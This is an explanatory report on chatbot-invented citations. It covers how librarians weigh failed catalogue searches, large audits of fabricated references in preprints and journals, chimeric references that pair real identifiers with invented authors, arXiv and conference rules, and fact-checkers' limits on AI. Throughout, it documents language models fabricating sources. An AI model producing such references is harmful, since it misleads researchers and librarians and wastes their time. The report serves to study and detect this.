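Librarians can't directly show that a work doesn't exist, so Marcyk tells people where a real article ought to be: "here’s where I’d expect to find it, and I’m not seeing it". The more likely a search is to find a work if it's real, the stronger the evidence when the search fails.

Suppose a librarian receives 200 requests, half of them for invented works, and searches for each work in a catalogue that holds 95% of real works. The librarian finds 95 of the 100 real works and none of the invented ones, which leaves 105 failed searches. Of these, 100 were for invented works, so a failed search raises the probability that a work is invented from 50% to about 95%.

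If the same 200 requests are for documents in an archive that has listed only half its records, the search finds 50 of the 100 real documents, and the other 150 requests fail. Only 100 of those 150 (67%) are for invented documents. The other 50 are for real documents that the archive holds but has not listed.

In general, if a search would find a real work with probability *c*, a failed search multiplies the odds that the work is invented by 1/(1 − *c*). This factor is 20 for the catalogue and 2 for the archive, so it would take five independent searches as weak as the archive search to raise the odds more than one catalogue search does.

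It matters just as much how likely the citation seemed to be invented before the search. Before ChatGPT, Marcyk could be "relatively certain" that a citation someone sent her existed somewhere, even if it was hard to get. The table shows how the same failed search leads to different conclusions depending on that initial estimate.

| Probability that the work is invented, before searching | After a failed search of the catalogue (95% of real works) | After a failed search of the archive (50% of records) |
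|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 2% |
| 50% | 95% | 67% |
| 80% | 99% | 89% |

In the top row, a work that the librarian can't find is still probably real, so it makes sense to keep looking. Librarians who trained under those conditions may now search for too long. The table also shows why asking about the source is so useful. If the librarian learns that a chatbot supplied the reference and raises the starting probability that the work doesn't exist from 50% to 80%, a failed search of the archive brings it to 89% instead of 67%, with no extra searching.

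These figures assume that the librarian always finds a work if the catalogue lists it, but a garbled citation can prevent this. Ojala recalls "O. Uplavici", the supposed author of an 1887 paper on dysentery. Someone had mistaken the paper's Czech title for a name. The real author was Jaroslav Hlava, and the mistake stood until 1938. If the details are so poor that a librarian would find only 80% of the works the catalogue holds, the chance of finding a real work falls from 95% to 76%. If the odds were even before the search, a failed search then raises the probability that the work was invented to about 81%.

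Failing to find a work in a second catalogue usually adds less evidence that it was invented than one might hope, because catalogues share records and tend to leave out the same kinds of material. Suppose a requested work has a 50% chance of being invented, and two catalogues each hold 95% of real works. A failed search in the first raises the probability of an invention to 95%. If the second holds only a fifth of the real works that the first lacks, both miss 4 of every 100 real works, and a second failed search raises the probability to just 96%. If their gaps were independent, it would rise to 99.75%. When Schneider repeated Grabarek's search, he could mainly have found a mistake in how Grabarek had searched. A different kind of record, such as the journal issue's own contents list, is a better second check.

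Archives have more trouble than libraries in showing that a requested item does not exist. A published book leaves copies and catalogue records in many places, while a letter may exist only in one folder that nobody has described. Falls told Scientific American that "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn’t exist". The ICRC notes that when staff can't find a document, the citation may be incomplete or another institution may have it.

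### New rules and teaching at the desk

A library can't be certain that a work doesn't exist, so it has to decide when to stop looking. In December 2025, Falls said that the Library of Virginia would ask researchers to vet their sources before sending a request and to disclose any that came from AI. The library would also probably tell them that it must limit the time it spends verifying information. A time limit is reasonable for a suspect reference, but it is harder on people looking for real, obscure works, which also take the longest to find. Disclosure makes the limit fairer because staff can cut short the searches that are least likely to succeed. But people can only disclose AI use they know about, and many of the newspapers' readers did not know that AI was involved.

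People may hide their use of AI. AskAway warns its staff that asking directly whether a reference came from ChatGPT can make people defensive, and suggests asking "Can you tell me more about how you found out about this resource?" instead. The question is useful even if no AI was involved, since the answer may lead to the paper or web page where the error began.

Other librarians try to teach people before they make a request. *Did you know?*, a conference presentation by librarians at a community college, describes a campus announcement they made after spending more and more time on ghost citations at the reference desk and in classes. They report that it raised awareness, but given Ojala's experience, it is less clear whether awareness reduces requests. Warnings also go out of date. *AI Hallucinations with Citations* (University of Nebraska Medical Center) cites a study in which GPT-3.5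 fabricated 98.1% of the articles it listed and GPT-4 fabricated 20.6%. Both models were superseded long ago, and a student who gets five good references from a current chatbot may conclude that the whole warning is obsolete.

There is some disagreement about what to teach. Noe, Gibson and Monnier, in *Library Workers in Times of Hype*, argue that library workers can lead on AI literacy without using generative AI or encouraging others to use it. They want libraries to teach people how to verify information, and they worry about recommending a tool that then misleads someone. Blechinger (2026), in *Probabilistic Obliteration and Formulaic Fabrication*, sees invented citations as a chance to rebuild library teaching around the importance of attribution. San Diego State University's library, in its public answer to *What is an AI hallucination?* (SDSU Library), tells students there is no evidence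 that better questions solve the problem. Tay's findings suggest that choosing a better tool often does. For invented references, directing people to a search tool that draws its references from an index of real papers seems more effective than asking them to check every item in a chatbot's list. An ordinary database works too, so a library can do this without recommending AI.

American libraries now have common guidance on using AI. The American Library Association (ALA) formed a working group on AI policy at its 2025 annual conference, and the group eventually had 30 members, according to *ALA Council adopts Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* (American Library Association, 2026). The ALA Council approved the group's guidance on 28 June 2026 by 114 votes to none, with three abstentions, American Libraries reported in *Council II* (2026). The Council also told a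 committee to revisit the text and report back at its winter sessions. Members had asked for future versions to address copyright and give more weight to school librarians' views.

The American Library Association's *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* recommends making AI literacy part of the reference interview. Librarians should help people understand a tool's limits, compare its output with trusted sources and verify its claims, without shaming anyone for using or refusing AI. Libraries that adopt AI-enhanced search should keep predictable alternatives, including known-item search, which librarians need to test a citation. The ALA also recommends that local rules forbid staff from entering reference interactions into an AI system without formal approval. Under such a rule, a librarian could not paste a user's email into an unapproved chatbot to ask whether AI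 had written it. The guidance is advisory, and each library still has to write its own procedure for suspect references and decide how long to search.

The ALA's advice about shaming matters because many of these conversations go badly. According to Gizmodo, Falls suggested that people do not seem to believe librarians who tell them a record doesn't exist. Alison Macrina, director of the Library Freedom Project, told 404 Media that librarians had reported users becoming defensive about chatbots' recommendations. She was describing early results from the project's autumn 2025 survey of volunteers, so this is again evidence that it happens, but not of how often. The ICRC says in its notice that a missing reference does not mean it is withholding information, presumably because some people had suspected that it was.

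The user's suspicion makes some sense. The chatbot has supplied a title, a date and perhaps a box number, while the librarian has only a failed search. For a journal article, the librarian can open the issue's contents list and show the user that a different article occupies those pages. An archivist whose collection is only partly catalogued has no similar evidence to show, and shouldn't say flatly that the document does not exist.

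## Audits of invented references in millions of papers

Researchers can estimate how many published papers contain invented references by using software to look up every item in the papers' public reference lists. Requests at a library desk can't provide that figure. Several research teams did this in 2026, for collections ranging from 50 papers to 2.5 million. Their estimates differ far more than chance would explain, partly because the teams define an invented reference differently and partly because software often misreads genuine references.

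### Counting the rise in unmatched references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (May 2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. Three of their four collections come from preprint servers, websites where researchers post papers before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The fourth is a 10% sample from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

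The team searched by title and left out the 18.2% of references that had none. For each of the others, software retrieved the 20 most similar titles from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large indexes of research papers. It accepted a match if the titles differed by at most three characters, if one title began or ended with the other (which allows for a missing subtitle), or if the differences were no more than a tenth of the titles' combined length. This matched 95.1% of the references. GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, then removed references to news articles and other non-academic material, which left 2.33% unmatched. It also re-extracted titles that the software had misread, which reduced this to 1.54%.

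Finally, the team searched Google Scholar for the rest. They accepted a reference if the paper was there or if at least three records mentioned its title. A single mention might come from the paper whose reference they were checking. This lenient rule accepts invented references that enough people have copied. Tay describes one that has 43 citations in Google Scholar and may not have come from an LLM.

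Many references that still had no match were real, so Zhao and colleagues did not judge them one by one. Instead, they estimated the number of invented references from the rise in the unmatched share after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Before then, the share was small and fairly steady in all four collections, and the team treated it as their method's ordinary error rate. For example, if 0.3% of references were unmatched before ChatGPT and 0.7% are now, the estimate is that 0.4% are invented, but nobody can tell which of the unmatched references those are. The team also compared references to the same journal or conference over time, so that a change in what researchers cite would not look like a rise in invented references.

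Subtracting a baseline removes only the errors that stay constant. If the indexes took longer to add new papers in 2025 than in 2022, for example, the method would count some real recent papers as invented. The team's best evidence against this comes from eight students who searched by hand, without LLM tools, for 100 unmatched references from each collection, all from the third quarter of 2025. According to Zhao and colleagues, the share that did not exist broadly agreed with the estimates.

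| Collection | Estimated share of references invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN has by far the highest rate but a small count. Dividing the count by the rate suggests that its estimate is based on only about 40,000 references that month, so it is probably less reliable than the others. The team estimates that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in the whole of 2025. Their data stop in August, so they projected the remaining months by assuming the exponential growth would continue.

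Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, compare this audit with one that Topaz and colleagues published in The Lancet. The Lancet team checked about 97 million references and found 4,046 fabrications in 2,810 papers. One in 458 biomedical papers from 2025 contained at least one fabrication, rising to one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao's rate for PubMed Central implies roughly one invented reference for every eight papers.

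Most of this gap probably comes from differences in what the two studies counted. The Lancet team could check only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, and many invented references probably have neither. The team also counted a reference as invented only if its identifier didn't match and its title could not be found in the databases. Their total is closer to a count of well-supported cases, while Zhao's is an estimate of all invented references, including those that nobody could identify individually.

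Neither team can prove that an LLM produced any particular reference, but Zhao and colleagues found higher rates of invented references in arXiv subfields where more of the writing looks AI-generated (a correlation of 0.44). The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared, and they suggest that AI search and research assistants may explain the delay. That seems doubtful for dedicated academic search tools because, as Tay explains, they use ordinary code rather than the model to check each citation. Growing use of general chatbots seems a more likely explanation.

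### What moderators and journals let through

arXiv does not peer-review papers, but its moderators reject submissions they consider unsuitable. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 submissions that arXiv rejected between January 2022 and August 2025. By the end of that period, an estimated 2.2% of the references in rejected papers were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, the team estimates that 78.8% of invented references got through moderation, because arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects.

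arXiv was not systematically checking references, so the 78.8% does not measure how well a reference check would work. A moderator usually looks at the title or abstract and opens the paper if something seems wrong. Software also flags oddities, such as unusual bibliographies, for a person to examine. Moderators rejected many papers with invented references largely because those papers had other faults.

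To see whether journals do better, the team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central. An estimated 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions, which suggests that reviewers and editors rarely remove an invented reference from a paper they accept. Ordinary rewriting may account for some of the 14.7% that disappeared. The sample includes only accepted papers, so it doesn't measure how many papers with invented references journals rejected. Of 9,245 preprints with at least one unmatched reference, 3,992 had been published elsewhere by December 2025.

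### İlter's 17% and the correction

Software that misreads references can cause much larger errors than differences in definitions. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter posted an audit of 50 survey papers about LLMs, in which 17.0% of the citations seemed to be untraceable. İlter called these phantom citations and argued that the true share was probably higher. A reader, Rafał Wrona, asked how the 17.0% figure fitted with the paper's breakdown of failures. İlter re-examined the data and withdrew the figure in November. The corrected version is *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026).

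The January software read the papers as PDFs, and extracting text from a PDF often loses the spaces between words. When a DOI ran into the text after it, the software treated both as one DOI, and the link failed. Of the 154 citations that it classed as broken links, 116 had extra text attached to the DOI and 33 had a DOI that was cut short. The software also treated pieces of tables and captions as citations. It extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, although İlter had reported results for all 50.

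The papers also spanned four and a half months, not 16 as İlter had stated when interpreting a flat trend as a stable "equilibrium of decay". The averages for individual papers could not be reproduced from the archived data.

İlter checked all 939 supposedly invented references against the papers and found that none was fabricated. The new software confirmed 652 as real works, and 208 matched no reference in the papers and were probably fragments of other text.

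For the second audit, İlter read the bibliographies from the LaTeX files (the typesetting source that authors upload to arXiv), which avoids most of these problems. The software looked up each DOI and compared the registered title with the cited one, did the same for arXiv numbers, and searched two indexes for anything still unconfirmed. If a database did not respond, the software recorded the reference as "not checked" instead of "not found", so a failed lookup never counted as evidence that a work does not exist. Only eight references were marked "not checked", but the rule matters more when a service is down or blocks automated requests, as one index did during İlter's second pass.

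After reviewing the doubtful cases, İlter found 13 fabrications among 9,012 checkable references. That is 0.14%, about 120 times lower than the original 17%. İlter made the final judgements alone, with help from the chatbot Claude, and based 280 of the 326 verdicts on records already found instead of a new search. A few verdicts could be wrong, but not nearly enough to raise the rate back to 17%.

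### A chimeric reference taken apart

Nine of the 13 fabrications are chimeric, so they are harder to catch than wholly invented works. One cites a paper on REPE, a real method for helping language software work across several languages.

| Part of the reference | As cited | The real paper |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "REPE: Representation and Prediction-Level Alignment for Multilingual Intent Detection and Slot Filling" | "Code-Switching Can be Better Aligners", with a subtitle about the same two kinds of alignment |
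| Authors | Zhang, Chen and Zhao | Zhu, Cheng, Chen, Zhuang, Huang and Zou |
| Conference | EMNLP 2024, main proceedings | ACL 2024, short papers |
| DOI | Right format and publisher prefix for EMNLP | A different DOI |

A reader who searches for REPE will find a real paper on the right subject from the right year, and may well stop checking. The software compared titles and recorded a partial match, as it does for many real papers with misquoted titles.

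A chimeric reference, which mixes real and invented details, can seem more trustworthy after a reader looks up its identifier. One such reference has the correct arXiv number for Self-Refine, a well-known paper, but lists invented authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title.

İlter's automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine. Five others had titles so altered that the search no longer led to the real paper, which left no author list to compare. The remaining two were in a group of apparent title variants, and İlter had to read the entries to find them. The same two invented co-authors also appeared in a second false reference, which makes an ordinary human slip less likely.

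### Precision and recall

İlter's first pass flagged 49 references, either because it found no similar work or because the identifier led to a different work. Only 5 of the 49 were among the 13 fabrications, so precision (the share of flagged references that were fabricated) was 10%, and recall (the share of fabrications that were flagged) was 38%. The other eight fabrications were among the partial matches, so İlter had to review those as well.

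| What a person reviews | References | Fabrications found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not found, or identifier leads elsewhere | 49 | 5 | 10% | 38% |
| The same, plus partial matches | 326 | 13 | 4% | 100% |

When the software flags more references, a person reads about 25 for every fabrication, up from about 10. The 100% figure may also be too high, because it counts only the fabrications that İlter knows about. The software approved 8,645 references without comparing their authors, and nobody then reviewed them by hand, so some could pair a real title with invented authors.

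Other audits have had similarly low precision. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, confirmed 30 of 464 suspicious references (6.5%) as fabrications, and people spent time checking the rest for little benefit.

Precision is low mainly because fabrications are rare. Badalova and Mayr tested five reference checkers on 104 references, of which 33 had a serious problem such as a wrong DOI or a work that nobody could trace. The most sensitive tool, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references, so its precision was 47%. HalluCiteChecker had the same precision but caught only 18 of the 33.

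If RefChecker performed equally well on İlter's 9,012 references, it would catch 12 or 13 fabrications but also flag about 4,560 genuine references, so its precision would be about 0.3%. The tool would be no worse than before, but it would have far more genuine references to get wrong. Precision measured on a list where a third of the references are invented will not carry over to ordinary papers, so prospective users should ask how common invented references were in the test.

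### Thinly spread or clustered

Zhao and colleagues argue that invented references are spread thinly over many papers rather than concentrated in a few. On arXiv, the share of papers in which some references, but no more than 10%, were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. İlter found the opposite pattern. Two of the 50 papers contained 11 of the 13 fabrications, and 46 contained none.

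Much of this disagreement comes from what each measured. The worst paper İlter found has seven fabrications among 336 references, or about 2% of its list. All four affected papers are below 5% and would count as thinly contaminated in Zhao's analysis. Zhao's figures show that papers with mostly invented references are not the main source of the problem, but a small minority of papers could still contain several fabrications each.

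*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) examined four computing conferences and found no untraceable citations in the 2021 papers and 38 in the 2025 papers. Most affected papers had only one or a few, but in one paper over half of the citations were untraceable or had a reworded title.

| Audit | Fabricated or untraceable references | Papers containing them | Average per affected paper |
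|---|---|---|---|
| İlter | 13 | 4 | 3.3 |
| Bienz and colleagues | 38 | 13 | 2.9 |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | 30 | 14 | 2.1 |
| The Lancet audit | 4,046 | 2,810 | 1.4 |

Fabrications cluster to some extent. If each reference in İlter's sample had an independent 0.14% chance of being invented, fewer than one in a million lists of 336 references would contain seven or more fabrications. A writer who accepts one invented reference from a chatbot has probably accepted others, so finding one is a good reason to check the rest of the list.

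Clustering also makes İlter's estimate less certain than its 95% confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.25% suggests, because the formula for the interval treats each reference as independent. Without the two worst papers, the rate would have been about 0.02%. A sample of fifty papers is large enough to show that 17% was wrong, but too small to measure the fabrication rate precisely.

### Agreement between models

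Looking up every reference takes time, so some people ask several chatbots and trust the works that more than one names. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested this method with ten models that could not search the web. Most were small or mid-range, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and newer models have since replaced several. Naser asked the models for papers on 101 topics in four fields and checked 69,557 citations against three databases.

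Of the titles that only one model named, 16.5% matched a real work. The figure rose to 87.4% for titles that two models named and 95.6% for three or more. When one model answered the same question three times, 88.9% of the titles that recurred in at least two answers were real, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared only once. Naser's explanation is that a model invents something different each time, while several models will have learned about the same real paper.

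Agreement may therefore show mainly that a work is famous. Depending on the model, the typical confirmed paper had between about 360 and 1,130 citations, while Naser puts the typical paper in these fields at 50 to 100. The filter works for famous papers because they are real, but it will also reject real papers that only one model knows, and those are often the ones researchers most need help with. The models' answers are also not fully independent. Of all the titles that GPT-5-mini or GPT-5-nano named, 54% came from both. If invented references keep spreading through published papers, future models may learn the same ones and agree on them.

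The 95.6% may also overstate how well agreement works for references that models produce from memory. In one task, the models recalled papers from memory, but in another, Naser gave them a list of candidate papers and asked them to choose five. Models that choose from the same list will naturally agree on papers that exist, and Naser does not specify whether the agreement figures exclude this second task.

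The same two tasks probably also explain why Naser's rate of invented references over all citations, 41.7%, is lower than the rate for either prompt wording. Models invented 74.1% of references when he asked for recent papers and 55.0% when he asked for foundational ones, but only one model exceeded 55.0% overall. The rates by wording come from the memory task, which required at least eight papers per answer, while the overall rates appear to include the five papers that models chose from each list. If nearly all the chosen papers were real, combining eight papers from memory with five from a list would lower the average of the two wording rates to about 40%, close to the reported figure.

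Even with this explanation, 74.1% is too high to quote as the chance that a reference is invented. Naser's strict test scored each citation on its title, authors and year, and counted anything below 80 out of 100 as a hallucination. On this test, the models' hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% to 56.8%. But 58% of the citations it counted as hallucinations scored between 65 and 79, and when Naser had another model check 75 citations in that range, it classified 71 as real. Counting all citations in that range as real lowers the rates to between 9.3% and 23.8%. All ten models did worse when Naser asked for recent papers, so the direction of the wording effect is more reliable than its size.

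Naser also reports that no model produced a citation unless asked for one. That means little, because this part of the test included an instruction not to cite anything.

### What arXiv and publishers have done

By January 2026, arXiv had stopped accepting unpublished review papers in computer science, on the grounds that LLMs were writing so many of them. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) found that generated text was more common in review papers than in other papers. But there are so many more non-review papers that almost six times as many of them were LLM-generated. The rule therefore doesn't affect most LLM-generated papers, and it could halve the number of papers in one subfield, Computers and Society.

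In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for anyone whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check an LLM's output. Such evidence includes invented references and chatbot comments left in the text, 404 Media reported. After the ban, arXiv will take an author's papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them, according to the statement quoted by FlowingData (2026). The section chair must confirm each case, and authors can appeal, The Next Web reported.

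A high standard of proof makes sense for a penalty this severe. About nine in ten flags from a tool like İlter's first pass would be wrong, so someone must search for the flagged work by hand, much as a librarian does, before arXiv bans anyone. That limits how many cases arXiv can pursue. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts who welcomed the ban doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale.

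An invented reference is also weaker proof of unchecked AI output than the rule implies. Bienz and colleagues point out that an author may have copied it from Google Scholar or another trusted source. It is still strong evidence that the author never opened the cited work. Disclosure rules seem to help little. All four conferences Bienz's team studied required authors to acknowledge AI use, but none of the papers acknowledged using it for citations.

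In October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Gault (2026) reports that submissions had doubled in two years and moderators were struggling to keep up. Submissions still reached about 42,000 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). If the cap eventually slows the growth, moderators may have more time per paper, but it doesn't directly address invented references.

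Organisers of language technology conferences have begun checking references themselves. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three of the field's conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. Badalova and Mayr report that the organisers of one of these conferences, ACL, checked the final versions of papers for 2026 and found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 accepted papers. The organisers have issued a statement on rejecting such papers without review.

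Checking that a reference exists has limits even when done properly. Bienz and colleagues traced one suspicious title to an unfinished paper with empty figures on ResearchGate, uploaded on the day of the conference's submission deadline. İlter still recommends automatic checks when authors submit a paper, provided the software shows its evidence and uncertainty rather than a simple pass or fail. These checks would be easiest on arXiv, where about 61% of the papers in Zhao's audit came with LaTeX files. For the rest, software would have to read the PDF, which caused most of İlter's false phantoms.

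## How fact-checkers use AI: interviews and newsroom rules

In much of their work with AI, fact-checkers let software narrow the possibilities and then confirm the results themselves. *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) draws on interviews with 29 fact-checkers from 28 organisations that together operate in 41 countries. Some used ordinary chatbots, while others had built their own systems or offered the public a chatbot that checks claims. The interviewees described AI as an assistant in a process that people run, and they set firm limits on what they would automate.

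The interviews took place between May and September 2025. According to a companion paper, *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026), participants had to work for an IFCN signatory and already use generative AI in their jobs. The sample therefore leaves out fact-checkers who refuse to use AI, and it can't show how common any practice is.

### What fact-checkers give to AI and what they keep

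Cuartielles (2026) interviewed people from 19 fact-checking organisations in the summer of 2024 for *Mapping AI uses and perceptions in fact-checking organisations in Mediterranean Europe* and found that they used AI mainly to watch for and collect false claims. Only seven of the organisations had built their own tools.

The best-known in-house system belongs to Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. *The UK’s fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections* (Nyariki, 2025) describes how the software collects headlines and social media posts, transcribes broadcasts, and processes more than 300,000 sentences a day. A language model that Full Fact trained on tens of thousands of human-labelled examples picks out sentences containing checkable claims. The system then compares these with existing fact-checks, and newer generative models help it recognise reworded claims.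 More than 40 organisations in over 30 countries have used the tools.

Full Fact also uses AI to help select claims. Its software estimates how much harm a claim could do from how wrong it is, how believable it sounds and how likely people are to act on it. Staff then decide which claims to investigate. This is more explicit than the intuition that the Central European fact-checkers described in 2021–22, but the software has to estimate how wrong a claim is before anyone has fact-checked it. If it wrongly gives a claim a low score, staff may never look at that claim and so never discover the mistake.

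Fact-checkers now routinely use AI to transcribe and translate. They can confirm a transcribed quotation by listening to a few seconds of the recording, which probably explains why so few people object to automating transcription. Translations are harder to check for someone who doesn't speak the original language.

When fact-checkers search for evidence, they mostly use AI to find leads. For *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking*, Wolfe and Mitra (2024) interviewed 38 people at 29 organisations between October 2023 and January 2024. One had adapted GPT-3.5 to write Google queries in languages the team didn't speak, which would otherwise take hours. Another asked GPT-4 where a photograph was taken and sometimes got the right answer or a useful hint. In both cases, a person still had to open the sources and judge them. One interviewee saw little benefit in asking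 ChatGPT, because "it's just as quick for us to go and find it" and the team would double-check the answer anyway.

Fact-checkers were more reluctant to let AI write. Several of Wolfe and Mitra's interviewees used ChatGPT to tidy or restructure their own text, but many were deeply uncomfortable with AI writing a fact-check. They were happier to have AI criticise a human draft. One had built a small app to catch misspellings and geographical errors, and another described a Sudanese newsroom's plan to have a model look for wrong assumptions in finished articles. This use is fairly safe because a false alarm takes an editor a minute to dismiss, and a missed error leaves the article no worse than before, as long as the editor still reads it carefully.

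Interviewees in both studies wanted people to keep deciding whether claims are true, but software can end up applying a verdict anyway. The Spanish organisation Newtral has a model called ClaimCheck that recognises repeated claims, and Maldita.es, also Spanish, automated its WhatsApp question service in 2020. If someone asks such a service whether unemployment is at a record low, and it sends back a two-year-old fact-check that found the claim true, the software has applied a person's old verdict to the current unemployment rate.

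AI also helps fact-checkers reach an audience by drafting summaries and headlines or turning articles into narration for short videos. The most ambitious of these uses is the public chatbot. When Wolfe and Mitra did their interviews, one organisation was testing a GPT-4 chatbot that answered questions and collected rumours, and others were still building theirs. By 2025, some organisations in the Bozkurt study were running public chatbots. Editors can't read each answer before the user does, so these chatbots are hard to reconcile with the rule that a person reviews everything.

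Fact-checkers still have a strong reason to build them. Bozkurt and colleagues report that audiences increasingly ask general chatbots to check claims. At a 2025 panel covered by the International Fact-Checking Network, Andy Dudfield, Full Fact's head of AI, argued that fact-checkers should think about where their work needs to appear now that millions of people look for answers in ChatGPT or Gemini.

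The two sets of interviews suggest that fact-checkers' tools changed faster than their principles. In 2023–24, every interviewee called human review of AI output non-negotiable, and those interviewed in 2025 held much the same view. The samples differ, though, and only the later study was limited to people who used AI. In *Outsourcing, Augmenting, or Complicating*, Dierickx, Sirén-Heikel and Lindén (2024) interviewed 17 Nordic fact-checkers in two rounds, before and after ChatGPT's release. These fact-checkers were also open to AI but limited its use because they doubted its accuracy.

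### Work that readers cannot repeat

The fact-checkers in the 2025 interviews reported four persistent problems with LLMs: the models invent sources, give varying answers, make claims that are hard to trace to a source, and work less well in some languages. These problems are worse for fact-checkers than for other office workers because the IFCN Code requires signatories to give their sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the work.

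An invented source is the most obvious breach of this rule, because the reader has nothing to open. The fact-checker also has to spend time confirming that the source doesn't exist, as librarians have found.

A subtler problem is that other people can't reliably reproduce a chatbot's answer. An LLM usually picks among the likely next tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. One of Wolfe and Mitra's interviewees adjusted the setting that controls this randomness but found it hard to see any effect. Even without randomness, a reader who tries the question a year later may be using a different model.

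Fact-checkers can often get round this by publishing only the part of the work that doesn't depend on the chatbot. If a chatbot suggests which town the levee photograph shows, the fact-checker can match the church tower to a satellite image and publish the match, which readers can check without knowing that AI was involved. This doesn't work as well when the fact-checker finds nothing. If the article reports no evidence that the mayor made the remark, its value depends on which records somebody searched. When a chatbot did the searching, the fact-checker and the reader may not know what it missed.

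A chatbot's statement can also be true but impossible to trace, because the model can't reliably identify which of its training texts it came from. This makes it harder to meet the Code's requirement of more than one source for each key element of a claim. A fact-checker might treat a chatbot's answer as confirming a newspaper article when the model learned the "fact" from that same article.

Weak performance in smaller languages conflicts with the repeatability rule, because a method that works in English may fail when a colleague tries it on a similar claim in another language. It also conflicts with the Code's demand that organisations apply the same standard to every fact-check. If monitoring software transcribes English speeches well and Hausa speeches badly, politicians who speak Hausa will get less scrutiny, and nobody will see the claims it missed. Three of Wolfe and Mitra's interviewees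 had already complained about poor results in some languages, including local African ones. In 2025, a fact-checker whose organisation works in several parts of Africa told Bozkurt and colleagues that platforms' AI often takes questions out of context because its developers all work in one part of the world.

### Written rules and what happens in newsrooms

About half of fact-checking organisations now have formal AI guidelines. In *Fact-checking*, Fengler (2026) reports on a project presented at a German conference. The project compared the guidelines of 18 organisations with interviews about how fact-checkers use AI. The guidelines and interviews broadly agreed, and both stressed human responsibility and openness about AI use. The guidelines also often banned automated content production.

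This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the project compared what organisations write with what fact-checkers say, and people who know a rule are likely to describe their work in its terms. Learning whether they follow it on a busy day would require watching them work or examining their drafts.

The interviewees in that project also distrusted AI-detection tools and found results such as "60–70% AI-generated" hard to explain to readers. In an earlier study, *AI-Generated Misinformation*, Cazzamatta and Sarısakaloğlu (2025) analysed 136 verification articles published in Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom in 2023 and 2024, and interviewed 13 experts. They concluded that fact-checkers had still verified only a limited amount of AI-generated misinformation. Fact-checkers in the three countries used different methods to detect and debunk it, so they had no common standard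 of proof for calling something AI-generated. The articles include only the fakes that fact-checkers noticed and chose to cover, and they predate the large improvements in AI video in 2025.

*The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) provides better evidence on how rules hold up under pressure, although it covers general news organisations. Reisjå and Løvlie followed the Norwegian broadcasters NRK and TV2 and the newspapers VG and Dagbladet through the 2025 parliamentary election. They interviewed nine people, including each newsroom's AI manager before and after the vote. Reisjå was on leave from NRK at the time, which helped with access but risked bias.

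In January 2025, TV2, VG and Dagbladet expected to offer voters a chatbot about politics. By the summer they had dropped the idea because the answers were not accurate enough and test users showed little interest. NRK and TV2 had each hired a company to develop live fact-checking of debates. NRK first planned to show the results to viewers, then considered giving them only to presenters, but found that the system wasn't good enough even for that.

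The main obstacle at NRK was choosing which claims to check. Its AI manager estimated that a debate contains about 300 claims, of which perhaps three are worth checking. Low precision, which made reference checkers so laborious to use, would be a problem here too. If a program caught all three claims worth checking but also wrongly flagged one in ten of the others, the presenter would get about 33 alerts during a live debate, and about 30 of them would be useless.

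NRK met the same difficulty in a project on election videos from TikTok. It had hoped to look for misleading narratives and foreign influence, but nobody could watch all 10,000 videos. AI could have produced fact checks quickly, but the newsroom requires a person to approve them, and the manager said staff could not have reviewed that many by hand. NRK cut the project back to videos by parliamentary candidates and how much engagement they got.

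The newsrooms used AI more freely behind the scenes, especially to prepare quizzes that tell voters which party is closest to their views. In Norway, people completed NRK's quiz 2.9 million times in an election with 3.2 million votes. At TV2, a student intern prepared the quiz with AI and checked the AI's answers when something looked wrong. Four or five errors got through, which the intern attributed to inadequate checking or mistaken definitions. An economics journalist also noticed that one AI-generated question used a politically loaded term from the wealth tax debate, which the intern had not recognised.

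At NRK, an experienced quiz maker had planned to use AI extensively but gave up after finding serious errors. Correcting its suggestions took longer than doing the work without it. These two cases show how a rule requiring human review can fail when the reviewer doesn't know the subject well enough to suspect an error. They don't prove that experience explains the difference, since the newsrooms used different tools.

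Dagbladet's quiz maker put the same questions to two AI systems and double-checked the facts where their answers disagreed. This saves time but misses any error that both systems make. Colleagues also checked the quiz before publication, but the quiz maker did not know whether they had used AI. A newsroom could therefore record two human checks when both people had relied largely on the same model.

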